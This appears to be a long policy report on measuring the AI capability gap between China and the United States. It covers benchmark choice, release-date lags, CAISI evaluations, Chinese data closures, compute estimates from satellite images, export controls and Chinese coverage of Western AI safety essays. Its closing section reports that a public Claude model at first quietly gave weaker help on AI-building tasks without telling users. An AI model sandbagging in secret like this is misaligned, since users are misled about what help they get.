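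Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. It ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so a comparison with OpenAI alone might have put China in front. A Chinese commentary said its release would cut the gap between the best open and closed models on that index from 12 points to three (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime, though revisions to the index may account for some of the change.

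Swings like this make short trends a poor basis for forecasts. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend on one index and forecast that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. Raschka happened to measure the gap on that day and found that the leading open model was 93 days behind.

### Who chooses the tests?

Developers choose which results to publish and tend to favour tests on which their models do well. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark whose problems are mostly private, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

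In September 2026, DeepSeek announced in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its new model had surpassed leading American models on a software benchmark, scoring 74.2% against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI's held-out software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

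*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, provides the best evidence on how much the choice of tests matters. It uses about 110 data points from eight private and nine public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and records how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The results were almost the same for Chinese open models alone.

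The likely explanation is that some developers let benchmark questions into their training data or train their models for the kinds of tasks in public tests. But the private figure may overstate the gap. Private testers of Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. Some closed developers also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath problems, which could have raised its scores and made the gap look larger.

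### Which dates, and which models?

Most estimates measure the time between two public releases, but the result can vary considerably with the dates chosen. Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September 2026. The lag from that date was 52 days to Moonshot's launch of K3.1 Pro and 64 days to the release of its weights. By 3 December, with no stronger open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days.

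Averages tend to be higher than estimates made at a release, partly because the lag grows between releases. If a Chinese model is three months behind when it comes out and has no successor for four months, the lag rises to seven months and averages five. Epoch's seven-month average includes all the days between releases, while Raschka's figures of 64 and 95 days measure the lag at release, when it is lowest.

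Release dates can also be a poor guide to when developers built their models:

**lag by release date = lag by training date + Chinese delay before release − American delay before release**

If American companies wait three months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait one, a real lag of six months will look like four months. Outsiders rarely know how long these delays are, though Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model six weeks before the launch. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models.

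Most published figures are backward-looking and measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking estimate predicts how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. For K3, scaling01 put the backward lag at about five months, but projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch. The second figure is less certain because it is a forecast, but it is closer to what most people want to know.

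The lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch found that open models had been eight ECI points behind since January 2026 and counted this as four months. In scaling01's fitted trends, OpenAI gains about 14 points a year and Anthropic about 25. Eight points therefore equal nearly seven months of progress at OpenAI's rate and just under four at Anthropic's. If American progress speeds up, the lag in months can shrink even though the difference in ability stays the same.

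Many of these figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind, measured by the length of the tasks each kind can complete. Epoch notes that the two comparisons give similar results because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Among open models alone, China is ahead. On 3 December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost three months further back than K3.1 Pro.

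Leaving out China's closed models could make the country look weaker than it is, but in late 2025 it would have made almost no difference. Epoch gave Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max a score of 145.3, the same as the company's best open model.

### Objections to CAISI's evaluations

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and when it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, it warned that the models' shortcomings might threaten American national security. Critics may therefore suspect that it wants Chinese models to look weak. A popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News called the V4 evaluation a "hit piece", according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). Others objected to CAISI's choice of held-out benchmarks.

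CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance, so it did not pick tests after seeing V4's results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably did not set the model up badly. These are good answers to the charge of selecting results, but they do not show that the suite is balanced, since an evaluator can often guess in advance where a model will be weak.

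CAISI also changes its test suite over time. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 added a cybersecurity benchmark and omitted abstract reasoning, which had been one of V4's weakest areas. The change in tests may therefore explain some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six.

Outsiders cannot check a private test such as PortBench. But V4 did about as badly on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an independent foundation, and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI assembled from an existing set of hacking challenges. CAISI estimated V4's CTF-Archive-Diamond score from only some of the tasks. The LessWrong analysis found a similar lag on private tests, most of which were not in CAISI's suite.

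Other doubts concern how CAISI runs the tests. Its scores are sometimes lower than other evaluators' scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the official ARC-AGI-2 scores were about 85% for GPT-5.5 and 69% for Opus 4.6, compared with CAISI's 79% and 63%. Both models scored about six points lower in CAISI's tests, so the gap between them hardly changed.

CAISI also limits how much text a model may process on agent tasks. This keeps the comparison consistent but could lower the scores of models that need a lot of text to reach an answer, as some Chinese models do. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model used 150 million tokens (word fragments) on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million. Prompts also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so CAISI used it.

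In its July tests, CAISI turned off the external safeguards around American models to measure their full ability. That is reasonable for estimating a capability gap, but the results overstate what ordinary users can do with those models.

### Does the language of the tests matter?

Most of the benchmarks behind these estimates are in English, which might favour American models. No published study seems to have given leading models from both countries the same difficult tests in English and Chinese and compared the rankings. The nearest evidence is CAISI's 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which included an English knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) and a multilingual one (MMMLU).

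| Model | MMLU-Pro (English) | MMMLU (multilingual) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (US) | 89.8 | 87.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (US) | 90.2 | 83.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | 89.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (China) | 89.0 | 82.2 |
| gpt-oss (US, open-weight) | 85.5 | 77.7 |

Kimi was 0.5 points behind GPT-5 in English and 4.5 points behind on the multilingual test, MMMLU, so moving away from English did not help it. Among the five models, only the two leading American ones swapped places. This is weak evidence, because the tests contain different questions and MMMLU covers many languages besides Chinese. DeepSeek also reports that its V4 is behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on a group of knowledge tests that includes one in Chinese.

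Language has a large effect on censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers to political questions matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An evaluator who tested only in English would miss much of this censorship, though it has little bearing on whether the model can write software or solve equations.

Chinese and English-language commentators also reached similar conclusions about the gap. The research firm Trivium China (2026) cited two WeChat posts in reporting that V4 clearly lagged behind leading American models. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, specialists in Chinese AI thought V4 felt further behind than the three to six months DeepSeek estimated. 佘 put the gap after Kimi K3 at about four months, well within the range of English-language estimates, and relied on the same Artificial Analysis rankings that Western writers use.

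The midpoint of DeepSeek's estimate of V4's lag is 4.5 months, and CAISI's estimate is eight, a difference of 3.5 months. In the LessWrong analysis, switching from public to private benchmarks added about four months to the estimated lag. The choice of tests could therefore explain the entire disagreement, and there is no evidence that language contributed to it. Publication has a smaller role because, although DeepSeek chose which results to report, outsiders could download V4 and run other tests. They cannot test unreleased models, so secrecy could make all of these estimates wrong by months in either direction.

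## How do secrecy and closed sources distort Western estimates of China?

Because of secrecy, Western analysts underestimate China when they count only what they can see, such as papers or data centres, and often overestimate it when they fill the gaps with announcements, leaks or worst-case assumptions. Secrecy distorts estimates of released models least because outsiders can test them, so the largest uncertainties now concern computing power, unreleased models and military projects.

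### What China closed in 2023

On 1 April 2023, CNKI cut foreign users off from its databases of theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census results. The security services apparently ordered this, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). CNKI had about 1,600 institutional users outside mainland China, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*. Its main journal database stayed open, so foreign scholars could still read most Chinese articles.

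Foreigners also lost access to information about companies. Qichacha, a corporate database cited in US government reports on China's space capabilities, began requiring a Chinese phone number. Tianyancha, a similar service, became inaccessible from computers outside mainland China. Overseas users of Wind, China's top financial data provider, also reported losing access, although *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) dates the first cuts to Wind access to 2022.

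In May 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks had contributed to the restrictions. It named CSET and the Center for a New American Security, whose research dealt partly with the Chinese military's use of AI. CSET said the newspaper had included it because of its use of CNKI and other open sources. CSET researchers wrote in TIME that some of the reports had described how the Chinese military hoped to obtain American-designed chips.

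The studies were probably not the only reason CNKI acted, since China's rules on exporting data had taken effect months earlier, in September 2022. Many documents also disappear for mundane reasons. Brussee and von Carnap found that 22% of links to Chinese policy documents stopped working within two years, but in most cases the whole website was down or had changed. Only 2% of the links failed because the document had been removed from a working site.

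China later reversed some of the restrictions. The University of California regained access to CNKI's census data and yearbooks in March 2024 and to its theses by April, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). CDL's list covers only the university's own subscriptions and does not include the conference proceedings. Victor (2024) reports in *China's Thickening Information Fog* that some journals related to national security were still inaccessible.

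Since access was restored, a student in California can open a Chinese thesis again, but in 2026 ETO still has to count papers without CNKI, which makes Chinese output look smaller than it is. Government documents have also become scarcer. Brussee and von Carnap found that the State Council published 88% of its policy documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022, and that restrictions were growing fastest in technology policy. The science ministry did not publish its 2021–25 plan for science and innovation, and after 2019 it stopped publishing the value of grants for major national projects. Without those figures, an estimate of state spending on AI could be too high or too low.

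### When exposure closes a source

When an analyst publishes a sensitive fact and cites the public database it came from, officials can notice and close the database to everyone. The clearest case is Xinjiang, where local governments stopped releasing census data from 2019 because they feared it could be used as evidence of human rights violations. The evidence that this happened with CNKI is weaker and rests mainly on The Wall Street Journal's report.

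Officials have the most reason to close sources that embarrass them, so a growing share of the material still available is there because it suits them. Military AI, for example, is likely to disappear from view sooner than academic work on image recognition. An analyst who treats the remaining sources as a fair sample will underestimate whatever Beijing most wants to hide.

CSET expects the opposite error. Its spokeswoman Tessa Baker told The China Project that losing Chinese data could lead to "exaggerated perceptions of China's technical advances" built on hearsay and anecdotes. CSET researchers argued in TIME that the closures would strengthen analysts who assume the worst. CSET wanted its data back, so it had an interest in making this argument, and it was predicting an effect it had not measured. The excitement over Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021 fits the prediction, but the neglect of DeepSeek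 before January 2025 does not.

Researchers largely agree on whether to hold back from using open data. Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group told The China Project that someone will eventually use any open data, so restraint achieves nothing. That is probably true of a single researcher's decision. But when a source closes, historians and economists who never wrote about the Chinese military lose access too. Analysts could protect a source by leaving it out of the published version, though their work would then be harder to check.

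### The DeepSeek shock

In late January 2025, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day, a record. TechSpot reported that investors had heard DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a fraction of the resources that large American companies use. *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025) described the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as relatively unknown until the week before.

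Specialists had noticed DeepSeek much earlier. Its V2 model of May 2024 introduced a technique that greatly reduced the memory needed to answer users, and its low prices set off a price war in China. Liang gave a long interview to a Chinese technology outlet that July. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated it into English with notes and called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". On 31 December, ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) summarised the translation for a general technology audience. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, said SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months while the wider American public ignored it.

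The cost figure that alarmed investors had been public since December 2024, in English, in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It added up the hours that the chips had worked and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

**2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million**

Many people misread this figure in two ways. They attached it to R1, although it covered only V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The R1 paper did not state how much computing power the extra training took. They also treated the cost of renting chips for one training run as the cost of developing a model, although the figure excluded salaries, failed experiments and chip purchases. Patel and colleagues compared this mistake to quoting the price of one component as the price of the whole product.

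The low figure was also less surprising than it looked. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. V3 came out about seven months after OpenAI's GPT-4o, which many people compared it with. At that rate, matching GPT-4o should have taken less than half as much computing power by then (4^(7/12) ≈ 2.2).

Estimates of DeepSeek's spending and chips differed enormously, largely because they measured different things:

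| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Assumed rent for V3's training run | DeepSeek |
| Over $500 million | Spending on hardware over the company's history, as a minimum | Patel and colleagues |
| About $1.6 billion | Total spending on servers | Patel and colleagues |
| 2,048 H800 chips | The cluster that trained V3 | DeepSeek |
| About 50,000 chips | All the recent Nvidia chips available to DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund | Patel and colleagues |

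Both chip counts could be right, even though one is 24 times the other, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them. Some commentators described all 50,000 as H100s, Nvidia's full-strength chip of that generation, but Patel and colleagues thought that only about 10,000 were. TechSpot then presented $1.6 billion as the "true costs" behind the $5.6 million, although the same servers were also used to answer users' questions, run experiments and trade for the hedge fund. This correction exaggerated the model's cost and was about as careless as the first reports, which had understated it.

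The public misjudged DeepSeek mainly through inattention. Few people were following its work, so they underestimated its ability at first, and they later overestimated its efficiency because few had read the technical report closely. Patel and colleagues point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model with similar reported scores a month before R1, and it got little notice. Language played almost no part, because the technical reports were in English and a translation of the founder's interview was available. Secrecy made the cost and chip figures hard to check, and still does, but anyone could test the model's ability by downloading V3.

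### Measuring computing power from space

Outsiders can test a model without its developer's help, but nobody lets them count the chips in a Chinese data centre. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public records to estimate the capacity of Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia. They worked in four steps:

1. They identified the cooling equipment on each building. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the cooling shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough for 286 megawatts in total. Those in the site's northern zone had so little cooling that they probably held no powerful AI chips.
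2. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which showed that the blades were moving. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were running.
3. They allowed for empty racks. Reports put occupancy in the area at about 76%, which left roughly 170 megawatts in the three working buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).
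4. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would have been available, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

By Huawei's figures, a 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100. Cottier and Bye estimate that the whole Horinger site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of around 1.1 million. Horinger therefore has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If only the Horinger figure is uncertain, the share is between 3% and 12%, so Colossus 2 is far larger even at the top of the range.

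The last step is the least certain because satellite images can't show which chips are in the racks. The result is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, since the site would have used only about 11% of the 910C chips sold. But those estimates also went into the calculation, so this is not a fully independent check.

One site is weak evidence of a country's total computing power. China could have a less powerful largest site but more sites overall, although Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Chip production is a better guide to national capacity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

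Counting only data centres or chips inside China underestimates the computing power Chinese companies can use, because they also rent capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 12 times the capacity of Horinger. The figure could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If these numbers are even roughly right, satellite images of China don't show a large part of its developers' computing power.

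Measuring compute in H100-equivalents can produce the opposite error. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit compares the peak speeds of chips. By that measure, Nvidia's newer B300 is worth about 3.3 of Huawei's 910C chips (2.5 ÷ 0.76). But training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and Huawei's systems lose more time doing so. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a B300 does eight to ten times as much work in training as a 910C. Horinger may therefore be worth much less for training than 81,000 H100s.

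### What companies disclose about their chips

A leak in 2026 provided a rare inside figure. In the transcript of a private meeting with investors, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's current generation. Cunningham found this ratio reasonable for answering users, which depends more on memory than on raw speed. For training, Cunningham's own ratio would make the chips equal to only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's. Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek had paused a further fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. Founders may well be less specific with investors in future, much as Beijing reduced access to databases.

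Voluntary announcements tend to make China look more independent of foreign chips than it is. Huawei announced that its chips helped train DeepSeek's V4 but did not say at which stage. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly handle most of the later training and the work of answering users, but that there is no evidence they did the initial training, which takes much more computing power.

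The delivery company Meituan disclosed more about its LongCat 2.0 model, which it trained on over 50,000 Chinese chips. It published the size of the model and of its training data, from which Cunningham estimated the total computation:

**6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵ operations**

Meituan also said its chips had less memory than an H800, which ruled out Huawei's newer models and suggested the 910B or something similar. On these assumptions, the run would have taken about 33 days, so the claim is technically plausible. But Meituan did not disclose how long the run actually took, how often chips failed or how much of their capacity it used. Outsiders can therefore accept that China can train a very large model on its own chips without knowing how efficiently it does so.

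People who visit Chinese laboratories can learn things that don't appear in satellite images or company reports. After the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote for Asia Society that the shortage of computing power had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Laboratories had reorganised around it, though their engineers had to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. An analyst who looked only at chip totals could overestimate how much the shortage holds the laboratories back.

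### Closed models and the export controls of 2026

Chinese developers keep some of their models closed. In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without its weights and claimed that it rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Outsiders can test a closed model only through the company's servers, which could expose held-out questions to the company. Analysts may underestimate China's capability if they leave such a model out, or overestimate it if they accept the developer's own scores.

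More Chinese models could become inaccessible to foreigners. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had discussed limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 of them and restrict the export of 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

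China's draft export rules would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. They could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

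Several exceptions limit the damage to outside testing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover access through apps, websites or programming interfaces, or technology already public through papers and open-source releases. New open-source exports would still need licensing, though in a simplified form, so officials could perhaps delay or refuse the release of a particularly strong model. Companies had to register certain transfers from the day of publication, and public consultation on the rest closed on 15 November.

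Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights soon afterwards, on 4 November, supports that reading. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep publishing weights. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that open releases attract investors and talent, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve many users themselves. Still, Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce different rules for different levels of risk.

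If China held back its strongest models, Western estimates of its frontier capability would probably become too low, because analysts would keep testing the best model they could download. The capability gap would seem to widen even if Chinese progress had not slowed. People made the same kind of mistake when they took the disappearance of CNKI papers from OpenAlex for a slump in Chinese research.

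### What the military buys

Procurement notices are among the few public sources on Chinese military AI. Probasco and colleagues could still study thousands of them from 2023 and 2024, but the TIME essay lists contracts among the records that China closed to foreigners. Victor adds that Chinese books with unusual insight into the military have become harder to find, and that open sources rarely reveal secret weapons programmes anyway.

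Analysts can overestimate China's capability by treating requests in the remaining notices as working systems. They can also underestimate it by treating the public notices as a complete list, since the most sensitive purchases are the least likely to appear. These errors need not cancel out, because the overestimate concerns ordinary equipment, while the underestimate concerns the projects that matter most to a rival.

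### Fewer visits and a disputed conference

Chinese academics have needed their university's approval for foreign trips and collaborations since 2016, according to Victor. In 2020, universities began applying the rule to online events held by international organisations, and often refused permission. China has also restricted foreign researchers. In 2021, it banned the staff of MERICS, the Berlin think tank that published Brussee and von Carnap's study, from entering the country or dealing with Chinese organisations.

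American policy also keeps researchers apart. Scientists interviewed by The Wire China mentioned visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a US programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. An analysis of 1.4 million papers found that AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019. A professor at a leading American public university said applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find.

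Less contact probably leads Western researchers to underestimate Chinese work, especially the know-how and internal safety testing that companies do not publish. A fall in the number of Chinese students in the US could make this worse, since American chemists were more likely to cite Chinese colleagues who had trained in the US. Less contact could bias general impressions of China in either direction, because people who have never visited a laboratory can overestimate it as easily as underestimate it.

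Western rules can reduce what Western analysts see of Chinese research, as in the 2026 dispute over NeurIPS. The conference's first policy effectively barred submissions from companies under US sanctions, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The Wire China reports that the organisers had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. NeurIPS (2026) has since brought its policy back into line with those of other international conferences.

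The correction did not end the boycott. The China Computer Federation had joined CAST in withdrawing funding, and some Chinese scientists declined to help oversee peer review. A former area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. In 2025, China overtook the United States in the number of papers at the conference, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. If China's share falls at the 2026 meeting, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, the boycott will be part of the reason, and the paper count will understate Chinese research.

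## What do Chinese readers see of Western AI, and what do they miss?

Chinese readers can find almost everything that Western laboratories and safety researchers publish, and Chinese technology media often summarise the best-known pieces within a day. But these summaries tend to leave out the passages about China, which makes Western writing on AI safety look less adversarial than it is. Readers can avoid this problem by reading the English originals. They still can't see the models and research that American companies keep private, so American AI can look weaker to them than it is.

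### Four Western essays in Chinese media

The best measurement comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), an analysis of 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays predicting superintelligent AI within a few years. Calvin Duff is a British diplomat on sabbatical who trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese.

| Essay | Main subject | Chinese articles found |
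|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | Keeping the US dominant through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario of a US–China race | Over 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic) | The risks of powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 |

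Duff estimates that coverage of each of the last two essays reached more than a million readers. Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay's content. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" (roughly 12 articles) and 18% for Amodei's essay (roughly four).

Duff describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, but its neutral framing does not establish either, because a writer who disagrees with an essay or wants to post quickly can also summarise it without comment. The sample also covers only the kind of essay that attracts attention in technology circles, so it does not show how much Chinese readers know about topics such as European regulation or technical safety research.

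Wall Street News, a prominent Chinese provider of financial news, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. It kept the general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI. A Chinese headhunting firm's translation kept more of the passage but changed "CCP" to "large state entities".

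Duff suspects that individual writers and editors made these cuts without state instruction. The original essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese sources openly discussed the passages about China, which would be odd if the authorities had ordered everyone to remove them. Editors may also have thought their audience cared more about technology than geopolitics.

An earlier study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, also favours self-censorship as the explanation. It examined nine items, mostly from the first few days after "AI 2027" came out in April 2025. An article on two mainstream platforms reproduced the scenario's timeline but removed every reference to China. On a smaller site, a blogger covered the theft of American AI models and even Taiwan, in a post titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". The post had 24 views two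 weeks later. This contrast fits self-censorship, since writers with large audiences had more to lose, but both studies infer the motive from the pattern of cuts. Self-censorship is also hard to separate from censorship by the state or the platform, because people censor themselves when they expect either to punish them.

Some gaps may have nothing to do with politics. A user of the video site Bilibili uploaded a 46-minute excerpt, with Chinese subtitles, from a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. It stopped before the sections on racing with China and on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), so Chinese viewers missed much of the safety argument as well as the geopolitics. Several of the nine items gave the 71-page report's length as 76 pages, so their writers probably copied from one another. Fewer people in China may therefore have read the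 report itself than the number of articles suggests.

### The state's system for reading foreign science

Chinese officials do not have to rely on WeChat summaries because, according to CSET, the state has its own system for monitoring foreign science and technology through open sources. The system rests on statutes dating back to 1958, when a specialised university opened with a department of translation. It helped China develop nuclear weapons and now employs about 100,000 people at all levels of government, including collectors, analysts and field operatives. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Small Business & Entrepreneurship*, Hannas (2025) added that the work is an academic discipline in China, with its own degrees, manuals and journals.

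The Chinese word *qingbao* (情报) covers both "information" and "intelligence". CSET suggests this may help explain why Chinese agencies turn to open sources first, while American agencies treat them mainly as support for secret reporting.

The size of the system is uncertain. CSET's *Open Source Intelligence for S&T Analysis* puts it at more than 60,000 collectors and analysts. The larger figure includes field operatives, which may explain some of the difference.

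The United States has nothing comparable. Hannas, who built a CIA programme to track Chinese technology transfer, told Congress that American efforts to monitor foreign science were "frankly pathetic" (The Washington Times, 2023). During the Cold War, the government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service monitored foreign media, and many people considered it a major strategic asset. *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* (Cheng, 2020) reports that material from its successor, the Open Source Center, could be read only on government-approved computers, so a think-tank researcher in Washington could not use translations the government already had.

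The Chinese government very probably knows more about published American science than the US government knows about published Chinese science. It assigns far more people to tracking the other country's research, and Chinese scientists already read and cite American papers much more than American scientists read and cite Chinese ones. It is doubtful that this advantage extends to frontier AI.

Staff numbers show how much effort China puts into its system for monitoring foreign science and technology, but no published study seems to have checked how accurate the system's assessments are. Much of its purpose is to help China acquire technology, and an official looking for methods to copy may learn a lot about a foreign technique without learning how far ahead its developers are. The main accounts of the system come from CSET researchers who want Washington to build a National S&T Analysis Center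 of its own, so they have some interest in making the Chinese system look formidable. But their evidence is solid on the basic facts, because they draw on Chinese documents about how the system works.

Researchers who know about foreign work do not always act on it quickly. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher formerly at OpenAI, compared Chinese and American research cultures. Yao said that OpenAI began its efforts in 2022 and Chinese teams in 2023, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Yao thought this left differences in understanding that rankings hardly capture. OpenAI had been publishing papers on language models for several years by 2022, so a lack of published work is unlikely to explain the delay.

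Published literature is only one of China's channels for learning about Western AI. CSET (2019) surveyed others, including research centres abroad, company buyouts, joint research and the recruitment of foreign-trained experts. These can supply know-how that papers leave out, and Yao's career shows how knowledge moves with people. But US testers can download most of China's best models, while Chinese testers cannot download the best American ones, and no system for reading foreign literature can make up for that.

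### What reading English cannot supply

Anthropic does not officially offer its Claude models in China, but programmers there use them. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Chinese social media are full of posts about Claude. Chinese developers can therefore form a view of the models Americans can buy, even if testing them is less convenient.

Models that almost nobody can buy are a bigger problem. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general users because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and organisations access for defensive work. No Chinese company took part. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, predicted that if companies stopped offering their flagship models to the public, lagging laboratories would struggle even to find out how those models solve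 problems.

A company can withhold a model and still disclose what it can do, though. The Chinese technology account Cyber Zen Heart observed that Anthropic would not let people use Mythos but was telling them exactly how strong it was. According to ChinaTalk, few Chinese observers loudly doubted those claims. Unannounced models pose a larger risk to estimates of the frontier.

Limits on what a public model will do can also mislead testers. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards. At first, it gave weaker help with building highly capable AI without telling users, according to *Behold Mythos!*. After developers criticized this, Anthropic changed the model so that it refuses such requests or passes them to a less capable model, and tells the user either way. Before that change, a Chinese laboratory that tested Fable 5 on AI research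 could have underrated it without knowing that its help was limited. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reported that experts expected the limits to hinder Chinese developers.

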